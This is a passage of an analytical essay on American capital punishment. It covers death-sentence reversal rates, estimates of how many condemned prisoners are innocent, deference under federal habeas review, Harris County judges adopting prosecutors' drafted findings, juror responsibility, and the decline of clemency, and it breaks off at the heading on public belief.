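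Critics offered another explanation for the high reversal rates. The Los Angeles Times' *Myths Aside, Death Row Isn’t Filled With Innocents*, an opinion article from 2002, argues that the states with the most reversals include those that seek death least and spend most on defending accused murderers. If so, a high rate may partly reflect how much a state spends on lawyers who look for errors. But Columbia University's *Reversals of death sentences* summarises a statistical analysis of the 1973–1995 sentences that found higher reversal rates where death sentences were more common. That analysis deserves more weight than the article's example of Oregon, and it fits the view that states which use the penalty widely include weaker cases. The two sides may agree about lawyers, since Liebman (2002) told the Senate that a well-trained and well-paid defence lawyer at trial is the best way to weed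 out weak cases.

### Disputes over what to count

Hoffmann objected that the 68% figure was an extrapolation, because many death sentences had not yet been through every round of review. He preferred to divide the number of sentences overturned by the number imposed. Some opponents of the death penalty wanted to count only cases with a final outcome.

| What is counted | Calculation | Share overturned |
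|---|---|---|
| All sentences imposed | 2,377 ÷ 5,760 | 41% |
| Sentences reviewed, round by round | 1 − (0.59 × 0.90 × 0.60) | 68% |
| Only sentences with a final outcome | 2,377 ÷ 2,739 | 87% |

In *Look Who's Extrapolating*, West, Fagan and Liebman (2001) reply that the lowest figure counts every pending case as sound, while the highest leaves out cases that had passed one round and were waiting for the next. The round-by-round figure is the best of the three. It still involves some extrapolation, though they deny this, because it depends on the 599 cases that reached a federal decision resembling the 1,839 still waiting. The older cases may have been worse, since states were then working with new statutes.

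*Capital Appeals Revisited* (Latzer and Cauthen, 2000) makes the more basic objection that most reversals concern whether a murderer should die or go to prison, and so are weak evidence that states condemn innocent people. The paper separates errors about guilt from errors about the sentence, and estimates that courts set aside only about 27% of capital convictions. Most of those defendants were later convicted again.

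Liebman and his colleagues answer in *Death Matters* that states differ in which questions they assign to the guilt stage and which to the sentencing stage. California jurors decide at the guilt stage whether a killing was first-degree murder, while Texas jurors decide this at the sentencing stage. Latzer and Cauthen would therefore count the same mistake as an error about guilt in one state and about the sentence in the other. The more important reply is that a wrong death sentence leads to an irreversible act even if the prisoner is guilty. If a lawyer never tells the jury that the defendant acted under duress, the state may execute someone whom a properly informed jury would have sent to prison.

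Hoffmann's deeper objection is that many reversals correct no injustice. A judge troubled by one death sentence but able to overturn it only on procedural grounds may have to announce a new rule. Other courts must then apply the rule to prisoners whose sentences nobody doubts. Hoffmann later wrote that the reversal rate proved only that many cases had to go back for a new trial or sentencing hearing.

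The original study extended the retrial results beyond the post-conviction round, although West and colleagues, who cite those results, insist that they never did. In the study's example of 100 death sentences, the researchers applied the 82% figure to all 68 reversals and concluded that 56 of the prisoners did not deserve death. But about 80% of the actual reversals came on direct appeal, where the researchers had no retrial results. Judges may have overturned those sentences for equally serious reasons, as the researchers argue, but nobody in this debate had the data to show it.

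### How many condemned prisoners are innocent

In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) studied exonerations, which are official decisions that a convicted person is no longer legally guilty of the crime. Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, 117 (1.6%) were exonerated through proceedings that began by the end of 2004.

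The true share of innocent people is probably higher, because the search for errors slows sharply when a prisoner leaves death row. Prisoners facing execution nearly always have lawyers, and judges take their claims seriously. Those whose sentences are reduced to life imprisonment lose most of that attention, and in the study they were exonerated at only about an eighth of the rate. More than a third of the people studied had left death row through such reductions. Many others had arrived too recently for anyone to have found an error.

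The researchers handled this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study before it ends. Here it measures exoneration instead of death. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 prisoners on death row, ten are exonerated in the first ten years, and 490 then move to ordinary prison. Of the 500 who stay, another ten are exonerated in the next ten years. Dividing 20 by 1,000 gives 2%, but this ignores what a longer search might have found among the 490. Survival analysis calculates the rate for each period from the prisoners still on death row. The chance of no exoneration is 99% in the first period and 98% in the second, so the chance of exoneration over both is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or almost 3%.

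With the real data, the estimate after 21.4 years was 4.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. The method assumes that prisoners who left death row would have been exonerated at the same rate as those who stayed. This is unlikely, because officials try to avoid executing people who may be innocent, and judges may be more willing to reduce a sentence if they doubt the prisoner's guilt. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation, assuming that no executed prisoner would have been exonerated and that those moved to prison would have been exonerated at twice the average rate, and got 4.4%. If those moved to prison would have been exonerated at only the average rate, the same formula would give about 3.3%.

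Some exonerated people may be guilty. If a tenth of them were, the 4.1% estimate would fall to 3.7%. The researchers think that undiscovered innocent prisoners outnumber guilty people who were exonerated, and they call 4.1% conservative. The estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can check directly, but it seems hard to avoid concluding that the rate is a few percent.

Gross told the Death Penalty Information Center that the estimate implied more than 200 of the nearly 8,500 people sentenced to death since 1973 were innocent but undiscovered, in addition to the 138 who had been exonerated. By that estimate, the legal system had identified about 40% of the innocent people it condemned. It probably avoided executing a larger share, because many left death row for reasons other than exoneration. But Gross and colleagues think it almost certain that several of the 1,320 people executed between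 1977 and the time of their study were innocent.

Justice Antonin Scalia gave a much lower figure in Kansas v. Marsh (2006), putting the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. He was quoting Joshua Marquis, an Oregon prosecutor, who had multiplied the known exonerations by about ten to allow for undiscovered ones and divided the result by 15 million felony convictions. The known exonerations came almost entirely from murder and rape cases, but Marquis divided by convictions for all felonies, including burglary and drug possession. About 95% of felony convictions follow guilty pleas, and few of them receive any later scrutiny. Of people sentenced to death, 1.6% have already been exonerated, nearly 60 times Scalia's rate.

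### How exonerations happen

Exonerations take about ten years on average. Gross and colleagues found that DNA testing after conviction produced only 18 of 142 death-row exonerations since 1973. DNA is more useful in rape cases than in most murder cases.

Before a death row prisoner is exonerated, a court has often already found a legal error in the case. Oklahoma sentenced Ronald Williamson to death in 1988, and he won a new trial in 1997 because his lawyer had been inadequate. The reversal kept him alive until DNA tests cleared him two years later, while he was waiting for that trial. Louisiana sentenced John Thompson to death in 1985. He asked for a new trial in 2001 because of new evidence, but the court at first only reduced his sentence to life imprisonment. He appealed again, and a jury acquitted him in 2003.

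### Federal review after 1996

Congress narrowed federal habeas review with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. A prisoner now normally has one year to file a petition and needs an appeals court's permission to file a second. If the second petition relies on new facts, the prisoner must show a constitutional violation and provide clear and convincing evidence that, without the violation, no reasonable jury would have convicted. Federal judges must also presume that a state court's findings of fact are correct unless the prisoner has clear and convincing evidence against them. This applies even if the state judge copied the findings from a prosecutor's draft.

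The Act also requires deference on questions of law. Before 1996, a federal judge could decide independently whether a state had violated the Constitution. Now, if a state court has rejected the claim on its merits, the federal judge can intervene only if that decision contradicted Supreme Court precedent, applied it unreasonably, or rested on an unreasonable view of the facts. In Harrington v. Richter (2011), the Supreme Court held that a state ruling stands as long as "fairminded jurists could disagree" about whether it was correct. A federal judge who is convinced that a state court was wrong may therefore still have to let the execution go ahead.

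Prisoners have won less often since then. Nancy King, Fred Cheesman and Brian Ostrom (2007) found that judges granted relief in about one in eight completed cases among capital petitions filed in federal trial courts from 2000 to 2002, compared with two in five in the earlier period. The comparison is imperfect, because only the earlier figure includes the results of appeals, and state courts may also have improved. But if federal judges overturn only an eighth of the sentences that reach them and the earlier rounds are unchanged, about 46 of every 100 sentences pass all three rounds, compared with 32 before.

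Deference saves time and does little harm if the state judge examined the claim carefully. If not, the federal judge may have to accept the state judge's mistake. The third round is then no longer an independent check, and it adds less protection than an independent review would.

### The "heightened" standards that courts cite

In the same 2006 opinion, Scalia wrote that capital cases receive "especially close scrutiny at every level". The Supreme Court has required heightened reliability in death penalty cases since 1976. In *The Illusion of Heightened Standards in Capital Cases* (2023), VanCleave found that many of the state and federal courts that discuss this requirement cite it and then apply the same test as in any other criminal case.

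Some courts even used the requirement against the defendant. In the case of Lezmond Mitchell, whom the federal government executed in 2020, judges relied on it to give prosecutors more latitude at the sentencing hearing. VanCleave argues that this language gives people false confidence in the process, making it an example of a safeguard that legitimizes a practice without constraining it.

VanCleave does not claim that capital defendants are worse off than others overall. They usually have more lawyers and more rounds of review, and Gross and colleagues attribute the high rate of death-row exonerations to this extra effort. Much of the closer scrutiny in capital cases therefore seems to come from the time and money spent on them rather than from stricter legal tests.

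### Glossip v. Oklahoma

In 1997 Justin Sneed beat Oklahoma City motel owner Barry Van Treese to death. Sneed said the motel's manager, Richard Glossip, had offered him money to do it, and he avoided the death penalty by testifying against Glossip. A state court threw out Glossip's first conviction because his lawyer had performed badly. In 2004 a second jury sentenced Glossip to death, and that sentence passed all three rounds of review. In September 2015 the state called off his execution at the last moment because officials had obtained the wrong drug.

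In 2023 the state released prosecutors' notes suggesting they had known that Sneed was treated by a jail psychiatrist, who prescribed him lithium. Sneed had told the jury that he never saw a psychiatrist, and the prosecutors had not corrected him. Oklahoma's attorney general asked the state's highest criminal court to overturn the conviction, but the court refused.

The U.S. Supreme Court voted five to three in February 2025 to order a new trial. It was reviewing the state court's decision directly, so the 1996 Act's rules on deference did not apply. The ruling was about false testimony and did not decide whether Glossip was innocent. The attorney general later announced that the state would try him for murder again but would not seek death. Oklahoma would have executed Glossip more than seven years before the notes came out if officials had obtained the right drug in 2015.

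## How closely Harris County judges reviewed death sentences

When a condemned prisoner in Texas has new evidence that his trial was unfair, he normally takes it first to the court that convicted him. *The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (Steiker, Marcus and Posel, 2018) examined how judges in Harris County, which includes Houston, had handled this evidence since 1995. In 96% of contested rulings, the judge adopted everything the prosecutors had drafted, word for word. Death sentences from Harris County have led to more executions than those from any state other than Texas.

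### The 1995 procedure

Texas enacted its current rules for post-conviction review of death sentences in 1995. The prisoner files an application arguing that his trial violated the Constitution, often with affidavits (sworn written statements) from witnesses and experts. Prosecutors respond, and may attach an affidavit from the trial lawyer defending his work. Within 20 days, the judge must decide whether the sides disagree about any important fact that no court has settled. If they do, the judge must list the disputed points and choose how to resolve them, for example by ordering more affidavits or hearing witnesses in person.

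Both sides also submit proposed findings, which are numbered statements of fact and law that they want the judge to adopt. One side might propose a finding that the trial lawyer's affidavit is credible. The judge is supposed to consider both drafts, issue written findings and recommend whether to grant relief, such as a new trial. Only the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, can grant relief.

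### What the judges signed

The researchers searched state archives and the county clerk's files, and compared the prosecutors' drafts with the findings that judges signed. They had complete records for 199 sets of findings. In eight of these, prosecutors had supported relief or further review. The other 191 were contested:

| What the judge did | Sets of findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the prosecutors' draft without changing its heading | 167 | 87% |
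| Adopted all the prosecutors' findings with cosmetic changes | 16 | 8% |
| Recommended denying relief, in original findings | 2 | 1% |
| Recommended relief | 6 | 3% |

The court's official decisions in the first row still had titles such as "Respondent's Proposed Findings of Fact". Of the 40 judges with complete records, 34 adopted every prosecution finding in every contested case.

This approval rate reveals more about the quality of review than approval rates usually do, because each draft contained so many separate statements. Prosecutors proposed 21,275 findings and conclusions, or about 111 per draft. If a careful judge wanted to change 1% of them, scattered at random, that judge would leave a whole draft unchanged only about a third of the time (0.99^111 ≈ 0.33). A judge who left 96% of drafts unchanged would be objecting to only about one statement in 2,600.

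The calculation somewhat overstates the contrast, because flaws tend to cluster and many findings record routine facts. A judge may also ignore a small flaw in a draft that reaches the right result. Even so, few lawyers writing for one side produce drafts that a neutral reader would change so rarely.

### Time, errors and missing hearings

Some judges signed prosecutors' proposed findings very quickly. One adopted 169 findings on the day prosecutors submitted them, although the record included a four-day hearing. Another signed a set six days before prosecutors officially filed it.

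Those dates may understate how long the judges had the drafts. Steiker and colleagues found handwritten notes suggesting that prosecutors sometimes gave judges copies privately. In one note, a prosecutor asked a clerk not to send a draft up because "I will give judge a copy". Any extra reading time would have come from the judge's private contact with one side.

An innocent reason is harder to find when a judge signs the prosecutors' draft before the prisoner's lawyers have submitted theirs. In Ray Freeney's case, the judge signed 13 days before both sides' drafts were due. In another case, a judge who wasn't assigned to it signed the prosecutors' draft by mistake, ten days before the defence filed its own. The assigned judge later signed an identical copy.

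The researchers could confirm live hearings in only 25 of the 191 contested proceedings, or 13%, though the records often didn't show whether one had taken place. A hearing matters most when a trial lawyer says he left out evidence for strategic reasons, because without one nobody can cross-examine him.

### Anthony Medina

A Harris County jury sentenced Anthony Medina to death in 1996 for killing two children in a drive-by shooting. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Schepers and Marcus (2025), asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear his case. Marcus also co-wrote the Harris County study. Schepers and Marcus say Medina's lead trial lawyer, Jerry Guerinot, handled 174 other felony cases and three other capital trials in about the same six months, and failed to interview most of the prosecution's witnesses.

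Medina's post-conviction application ran to 284 pages, with more than 70 affidavits and records. Several witnesses said that another gang member had fired the gun or had admitted doing so. His lawyers asked for a hearing, but the judge didn't respond. The judge signed an order, drafted by the prosecutor, declaring that no important facts were in dispute, and then adopted all 254 of the prosecutor's findings and conclusions.

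The findings relied repeatedly on an affidavit from Guerinot and described it as credible. The affidavit misspelled the name of his co-counsel, Millin, as "Mullin". The prosecutor's filings contained the same mistake, so Steiker and colleagues concluded that she had written the affidavit too. In it, Guerinot said he had deliberately left out records of Medina's good behaviour in jail because such arguments rarely impress juries. But the trial transcript shows that the defence made that argument until the prosecution objected that there was no evidence for it. A judge who compared the affidavit with the transcript would have had good reason to question Guerinot in person.

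### How deference compounds an unexamined decision

The Court of Criminal Appeals gives "almost total deference" to a trial judge's findings about past events if the record supports them. In 2002 the Texas Defender Service, a nonprofit that represents condemned prisoners, found that the court had adopted the trial judge's findings in 92% of the cases the group examined. The 1996 Act then requires federal judges to defer as well.

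In Medina's case, a federal judge held in 2023 that this duty to defer depends on whether a state court decided the claim, not on how well it did so. The federal appeals court for Texas agreed in 2024 that deference does not require "a full and fair hearing". By then, two state and two federal courts had rejected Medina's claims about his trial lawyer, but the prosecutor may have been the only one to weigh the evidence in detail.

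A hypothetical set of 100 death sentences with serious errors shows how much protection this can remove. In the first column below, each reviewer examines the evidence independently and catches half of the errors that remain. In the second, the prosecutors concede 10 errors in their drafts, and the trial judge signs every draft. The state's highest court adopts the findings in 92% of cases and catches half the errors in the rest. The federal judge, who has to defer, catches a tenth of those that remain.

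| Errors remaining after | Independent review | Dependent review |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge | 50 | 90 |
| State's highest criminal court | 25 | 86 |
| Federal court | 12 or 13 | 78 |

The three dependent reviewers together catch 22% of the errors. A single federal judge who owed the state courts no deference would do better by catching more than that. For the same reason, Steiker and colleagues suggest that Texas could abolish this round of state review, so that federal judges could hear the evidence and decide the facts themselves. The researchers think this would be better than the present system, and on these assumptions, removing a safeguard would increase protection.

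The Court of Criminal Appeals has been less deferential when a trial judge sides with the prisoner. It rejected at least three of the six Harris County recommendations for relief. One concerned Eric Cathey, who said he was intellectually disabled, which would make his execution unconstitutional. The judge held a five-day hearing and recommended relief on her last day in office. The higher court rejected her findings in a long opinion, in which it pointed out when she had signed them. When other judges signed denials just before leaving office, the court had accepted them without commenting on the timing.

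The pattern has continued outside Harris County. In September 2026 the court rejected a trial judge's finding that death row inmate Melissa Lucio was innocent (Runnels, 2026, *Appeals court rejects finding that Texas death row inmate Melissa Lucio is innocent*). The court may have had good reasons in each of these cases. But a court with limited time for close review should spend more of it on denials, because wrongly denying a claim can lead to an execution, while wrongly granting one usually leads to a retrial or a prison sentence.

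### Why judges signed

Steiker and colleagues give several reasons for the practice. Harris County trial judges have no law clerks to help them write long rulings, and they had many capital cases to review, since the county sent more than 50 people to death row between 1999 and 2003. Judges also run in partisan elections, where opponents can attack them for granting relief. At least 37 of the 47 judges who signed findings had once worked for the county's district attorney.

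The researchers also blame the rule that sends a case back to the court of conviction. A judge who spent weeks presiding over a trial may be reluctant to find that it was unfair. They note that judges recommended relief more often when another judge had presided over the trial. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the judge who adopted the findings against Medina had not presided over his trial.

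They think the practice lasted mainly because higher courts kept accepting the results. A judge who signed a draft unread saved many hours of work and faced little risk of reversal. Texas could require judges to write independent findings, but judges could easily evade such a rule, as the 16 sets with cosmetic changes show. The Court of Criminal Appeals could do more by sending back copied findings.

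Cursory review may also weaken the claims that reach the judge. The researchers argue that lawyers have less reason to track down witnesses if they expect the judge to sign the prosecutors' draft anyway. Poorly investigated applications then reinforce the judge's belief that prisoners' claims are baseless. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure how much work the lawyers did, and overwork could also lead to poor investigation. The Wren Collective, which investigated capital defence in the county, notes that news outlets had reported for decades on lawyers there who had too many cases and missed deadlines. Medina's long application shows that some lawyers did investigate, even though they were unlikely to win.

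### Whether the prosecutors' drafts were right

Judges may have adopted the state's drafts without rewriting them because most of these claims lacked merit and the prosecutors described them accurately. A busy judge could read both drafts, agree with the state's and see no reason to change it. The Attorney General of Texas (2025) defends the ruling against Medina this way in *Respondent's Brief in Opposition to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, arguing that the judge "merely disagreed with him", that typing errors do not prove a failure to read, and that the Court of Criminal Appeals reviewed the record independently. The Attorney General adds that some of the new witnesses would have repeated what the jury had already heard.

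This explanation could account for most prisoners losing. It is less convincing as a reason why judges almost never changed the drafts, and it doesn't explain why some signed before seeing the other side's draft. The copying is strong evidence of poor review, but we can't tell from it how many of the rulings were wrong, because a judge can reach the right result without reading anything.

The case of Steven Butler offers a partial test, because an important piece of evidence changed after the first ruling. A judge had rejected his claim of intellectual disability, relying heavily on the psychologist George Denkowski. After the state's licensing board disciplined Denkowski, he agreed to stop evaluating death row prisoners for intellectual disability. The Court of Criminal Appeals told the judge to reconsider. The judge asked only the prosecutors for new findings and signed them unchanged.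 The main revision, made in at least 19 places, was to delete the word "credible" before "affidavit of Dr. Denkowski". The higher court accepted the result, with two judges dissenting. Other evidence might have justified the same conclusion, but a judge who had weighed that evidence afresh would probably have revised the findings more substantially.

Martin Draughon's case shows that judges sometimes signed findings against a valid claim. Draughon said he had fired above a crowd while fleeing a robbery, without meaning to hit anyone. The prosecution's expert testified that the fatal bullet showed no sign of a ricochet. Draughon's lawyer called no ballistics expert, although one later reported that the bullet had struck something else first. A Harris County judge rejected this evidence without a hearing by signing the prosecutors' findings, and the Court of Criminal Appeals adopted them. A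 federal judge then held a hearing and granted relief, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2005. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such errors were.

Researchers could estimate that by drawing a random sample of the 183 copied sets and asking retired judges to decide the claims from the original evidence, without seeing the prosecutors' findings. If the retired judges nearly always reached the same results, the drafts were probably sound, even if nobody had checked them. The retired judges would need live testimony for claims that depend on whether a witness is truthful. In new cases, courts could have judges record a provisional view before reading either side's draft.

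### Alabama, and Harris County since the study

Judges outside Harris County have also copied prosecutors' drafts. In Doyle Hamm's case, an Alabama judge adopted an 89-page order from the state attorney general's office one business day after receiving it, and left the word "proposed" in the title. Alabama tried to execute Hamm in February 2018, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. The speed and the uncorrected title closely resemble the Harris County cases, but one order can't show how often Alabama judges do this. In another Texas county, a judge adopted findings against Juan Castillo the day after prosecutors submitted them, without letting his lawyers respond. Texas executed him less than six months later, according to the Center's *Rubberstamping*.

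In 2019, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Freeney's challenge to the practice. Harris County judges now have fewer new capital cases to review, so they should have more time for each one. Juries there sentenced two people to death in 2025, compared with more than a dozen a year in the 1990s, according to the Texas Coalition to Abolish the Death Penalty's *Texas Death Penalty Developments in 2025* (2025). But 64 people from the county were on death row that December, and findings signed years ago can still bind federal judges.

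Some older cases have ended differently. *Death Row Inmate Gets Resentenced to Life* (Towery, 2026) reports that Clarence Jordan, one of Texas's longest-serving death row prisoners, was resentenced to life imprisonment, and that a Harris County judge recommended his release on compassionate grounds in June 2026. Jordan is intellectually disabled and had gone without a lawyer for decades, according to *Texas judge recommends medical parole for ex-death row inmate* (Nguyen, 2026). A stricter rule about how judges write findings would have helped him little in those years, because he had no lawyer to bring a claim.

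## Whether capital safeguards made death sentences easier to impose and accept

When a Harris County judge signed a prosecutor's draft unread, the prisoner gained no protection, but anyone who heard that a judge had reviewed the case could feel reassured. In *Sober Second Thoughts* (1995), the law professors Carol and Jordan Steiker had already argued that most of the law of capital punishment since 1976 worked this way. It gave "an impression of enormous regulatory effort" but had "negligible regulatory effects". If they were right, the safeguards may have done harm by reassuring jurors and governors who would otherwise have hesitated to let executions go ahead.

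### The 1995 argument

The Steikers use "legitimation" in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, which concerns what people believe. They are most confident that regulating the death penalty makes officials and jurors more comfortable with their own part in it. They are less sure that regulation persuades the public that the penalty is fair, and least sure that it strengthens people's faith in the wider social order.

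They reject the idea that anyone intended this. Judges who sincerely tried to make sentencing fairer could have produced the same effect if their efforts were more visible than their results.

The claim of negligible effects is easiest to defend for the rules meant to limit who could face death. A study that the Steikers cite in *Capital Clemency in the Age of Constitutional Regulation* (2024) found that 856 of 866 first-degree murders in Maricopa County, Arizona, had at least one of the state's aggravating factors. The claim is weaker for appeals, since judges overturned so many death sentences. The Steikers answer that most of these reversals concerned technical flaws in the new statutes and did not fix deeper problems such as poor defence lawyers. But poor defence work was the most common reason for reversal in state post-conviction review, and even a technical reversal can save a life,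 so the 1995 phrase probably understates what the appeals achieved.

In the 2024 article, the Steikers also separate legitimation from what they call entrenchment, in which a reform makes people more comfortable with the system because it has improved it. Their example of entrenchment is the ban on executing people for crimes they committed as juveniles. They count the ban on executing people with intellectual disabilities as legitimating, because states found ways around it. Georgia, for example, required defendants for decades to prove their disability beyond a reasonable doubt. Showing legitimation in the Steikers' sense therefore requires evidence that public confidence rose more than the improvement justified.

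### Sentencing rules that look like arithmetic

Before the reform, jurors who voted for death had few ways to shift responsibility for the sentence. The judge at Dennis McGautha's trial told jurors that they could act out of pity, and that the verdict had to express "the individual opinion of each juror". *Where's the Buck?* (Hoffmann, 1995) reprints the instruction as a model of how to make jurors feel responsible. The guided-discretion statutes instead gave jurors a list of factors to work through. In Texas, jurors answer questions about the defendant, and their answers determine the sentence.

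The law professor Robert Weisberg compared the older and newer jury instructions in 1983 and argued that the newer ones let jurors believe they had no choice to make. He likened jurors to the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who gave what they thought were painful electric shocks after a scientist took responsibility for the outcome. Weisberg had little direct evidence about jurors, but the Capital Jury Project later collected some. Its researchers interviewed 1,198 jurors from death penalty cases in 14 states, according to Foglia (2023), a criminologist who worked on the project.

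Some of these jurors treated the sentence as a calculation. One in Indiana recalled going down the list and finding more aggravating factors than mitigating ones. Another described the instructions as a series of steps and thought that if "all the pieces fit", the jury had a responsibility to return a death sentence.

Bowers's *The Capital Jury Project* reports early results from 684 interviews with jurors in seven states. None of these states required a death sentence when jurors found an aggravating factor. Yet 41% of jurors believed the law required death if the crime was heinous, vile or depraved, and 32% believed it did if the defendant would be dangerous in the future. About 80% thought the evidence proved the crime was heinous, vile or depraved.

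Bowers estimates that 21% to 33% of jurors both thought this had been proved and wrongly believed that it obliged them to vote for death. The share would be 21% if the two beliefs overlapped as little as possible (41 + 80 − 100 = 21) and about 33% if they were unrelated (0.41 × 0.80 ≈ 0.33). If the same jurors tended to hold both beliefs, it could be as high as 41%.

The misunderstanding was common, but it may not have caused many death sentences. Half the jurors said they had settled on a punishment before the penalty hearing began, 30% on death and 21% on life. Three-quarters agreed that the judge's instructions simply provided a framework for a decision most jurors had already made. Many may have chosen death first and concluded afterwards that the law required it. In that case the instructions made the verdict easier to accept but did not produce it. The instructions could still have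 changed outcomes by persuading undecided or reluctant jurors.

Georgia juries sentenced a larger share of convicted murderers to death after the reform than before it, as one would expect if Weisberg were right. But public support for the death penalty was growing in the same years, and prosecutors may have become more selective about which cases they took to trial. Weisberg conceded that there was no empirical proof that more formal penalty trials led to more executions, though he thought the formality might have been decisive in some cases.

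### Jurors who expect a later decision

A juror can also feel less responsible because someone else will review the verdict. In Caldwell v. Mississippi (1985), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the prosecutor had told the jury that its decision was not final and that a higher court would automatically review it. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that when a jury was divided, jurors who favoured death could use the prospect of an appeal to win over the others. The Court also saw a bias towards death, because only a death sentence would be reviewed, so jurors who wanted to leave the decision to a higher court had to impose one.

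Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, objected only because the prosecutor had exaggerated what the higher court would do. She thought judges and lawyers could give jurors accurate information about appeals. In Romano v. Oklahoma (1994), she accepted that such information might lessen the jury's sense of responsibility but said it was still constitutional. Under Caldwell, then, jurors may still rely on appeals as long as the state doesn't mislead them. Relying on appeals is risky even when jurors know the facts, because appeal judges seldom decide for themselves whether the defendant deserves to die.

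Hoffmann's interviews in Indiana show that jurors persuaded each other by pointing out that the judge would make the final decision. At the time, Indiana judges could override a jury's choice of sentence, and they told jurors that the verdict was only a "recommendation". Most juries agreed quickly, but typically one to four members wanted more time or were troubled by the responsibility. Hoffmann found that reminding these holdouts that the verdict was only a recommendation was among the most effective ways to win them over. After one woman gave way, another juror said that the argument "seemed to clear her conscience". Another holdout, who voted for death, knew that judges usually followed the jury but said that the word "recommendation" still relieved some of her guilt.

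The prospect of a later decision did not always make jurors more willing to vote for death. In one case every juror wanted a life sentence, but they disagreed about whether the defendant had intended to kill. They spent about eleven hours reaching a compromise because they feared the judge might send him to the electric chair if they deadlocked. On another jury, a holdout talked the others into a life sentence by asking whether they would throw the switch themselves. When they answered that this wasn't their job, he told them that voting for death was the same thing.

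Hoffmann selected these accounts and did not count how often a holdout's change of mind changed the sentence. He says his evidence cannot show how jurors' sense of responsibility affects the outcome. Also, the later decision-maker was the trial judge, who could replace the sentence for any legitimate reason, and jurors might rely less on a distant appeal court.

Bowers offers a rough comparison. Alabama and Florida let judges override juries, while in the other five states the jury's decision was binding. The project asked 605 jurors in these states to rank who or what was most responsible for the defendant's punishment:

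| Ranked most responsible | Judge could override (155 jurors) | Jury's decision was binding (450 jurors) |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant | 43% | 47% |
| The law | 37% | 34% |
| The jury as a group | 7% | 9% |
| The individual juror | 3% | 8% |
| The judge | 10% | 2% |

Jurors were more likely to name the judge as responsible for the punishment where the judge had the last word, and less likely to name themselves or the jury. But the difference is small and rests on about 16 jurors who named the judge in one group and 11 in the other. In both groups, about four in five named the defendant or the law. Jurors can blame a murderer for his own punishment with or without procedural safeguards, and we don't know how jurors before 1972 would have answered. The third or so who named the law are better evidence for the Steikers' argument, because a juror with "absolute discretion" would have found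 it harder to give that answer.

In *The Capital Jury Project: The Role of Responsibility and How Psychology Can Inform the Law*, the social psychologist Steven Sherman predicts that jurors who feel less responsible will choose death more often. In general experiments, people who felt personally responsible took more time over judgments and were less willing to risk a bad outcome. Sherman concludes that adding appeals could produce more death sentences, which would then need to be appealed. The inference is plausible, but the experiments concerned matters such as whether bystanders help in an emergency and how groups make decisions. They did not test jurors who had been told about appeals.

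Even if Sherman is right, appeals might prevent more wrong executions than they cause. In the hypothetical Texas sequence, where reviewers who deferred to one another caught only 22% of the errors, a 28% increase in wrong death sentences would cancel the benefit (1 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1.28).

Some jurors remained uncomfortable with what they had done. One had nightmares for months and lost weight. Members of another jury felt guilty until the judge told them, after the verdict, that the defendant was already serving a long sentence for another murder. The interviews are good evidence that jurors looked for ways to feel less responsible and that the legal procedure gave them some. The claim that this increased the number of death sentences is still an inference.

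### The decline of clemency

After the courts have finished with a case, a governor or pardon board can still commute a death sentence, usually to life imprisonment. *Capital Clemency in the Age of Constitutional Regulation* shows how rare this became:

| State | Share spared in the earlier period | Share spared since 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 20% (1923–1972) | 0.5% |
| Florida | Nearly 25% (1924–1966) | 7% for Florida and North Carolina combined |
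| North Carolina | More than 33% (1909–1954) | 7% for Florida and North Carolina combined |

The Texas figures are based on 92 commutations and 361 executions in the earlier period, and three commutations and 586 executions since. The 7% for the other two states comes from subtracting the Texas cases from the article's totals, which leaves 11 commutations and 148 executions. National counts of commutations since 1976 vary by source, but the Steikers say they all show a steep fall.

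Part of the fall in clemency could reflect better court review. Suppose a governor would once have spared 20 of every 100 condemned prisoners, and judges now overturn 68 of those 100 sentences before the governor considers them. If the 68 include all 20, the governor has nobody left to spare, and the lower clemency rate is no cause for concern. If judges overturn sentences for reasons unrelated to the ones that used to persuade governors, six or seven of the remaining 32 prisoners would still be good candidates for mercy.

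Better court review probably explains only part of why commutations are so rare, because governors can consider things that courts usually don't. Virginia sentenced Wilbert Lee Evans to death partly because jurors thought he would be dangerous in the future. He later protected prison staff during a riot. A federal judge postponed the execution to consider what this meant for his sentence, but a higher court reversed the decision and Virginia executed him. Better review is an especially weak explanation in Texas, because Harris County judges so often copied prosecutors' findings.

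The Steikers give several reasons why regulation would have discouraged governors from showing mercy. A governor who believes courts have examined a case thoroughly will worry less about a mistake, and can point to their rulings when refusing a request for mercy. The Supreme Court's 1976 ruling that the death penalty was constitutional also weakened the moral case against it. After courts had reversed so many death sentences, governors may not have wanted to spare more prisoners. The legal battles also made the death penalty a bigger election issue, so mercy became politically riskier. In the 1990 race for governor of Florida, the incumbent boasted in advertisements of having signed more than ninety death warrants. Capital cases had also become so expensive that a commutation seemed to waste the money already spent.

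Only the first two of these reasons depend on anyone believing that the death penalty is fair or justified. A governor who fears losing an election may refuse clemency while privately doubting the verdict. The fall in clemency could therefore be a side effect of regulation without being much evidence of legitimation. The Steikers measure the fall but infer governors' motives from the timing and the incentives.

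They also acknowledge that clemency for other crimes declined and that the politics behind mass incarceration played a part. But they argue that clemency was never as common in noncapital cases as in capital ones and didn't fall as fast. This makes it less likely that harsher politics explains the whole decline in capital clemency, though politicians may have faced more pressure over murderers than over other prisoners.

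Courts, in turn, relied on governors. In Herrera, a 1993 case about claims of innocence, the Supreme Court called clemency the traditional "fail safe" against a wrongful execution. If judges leave doubts about innocence to the governor, and the governor assumes judges have dealt with them, a prisoner can go through both reviews without anyone deciding whether he is guilty.

### What the public believed

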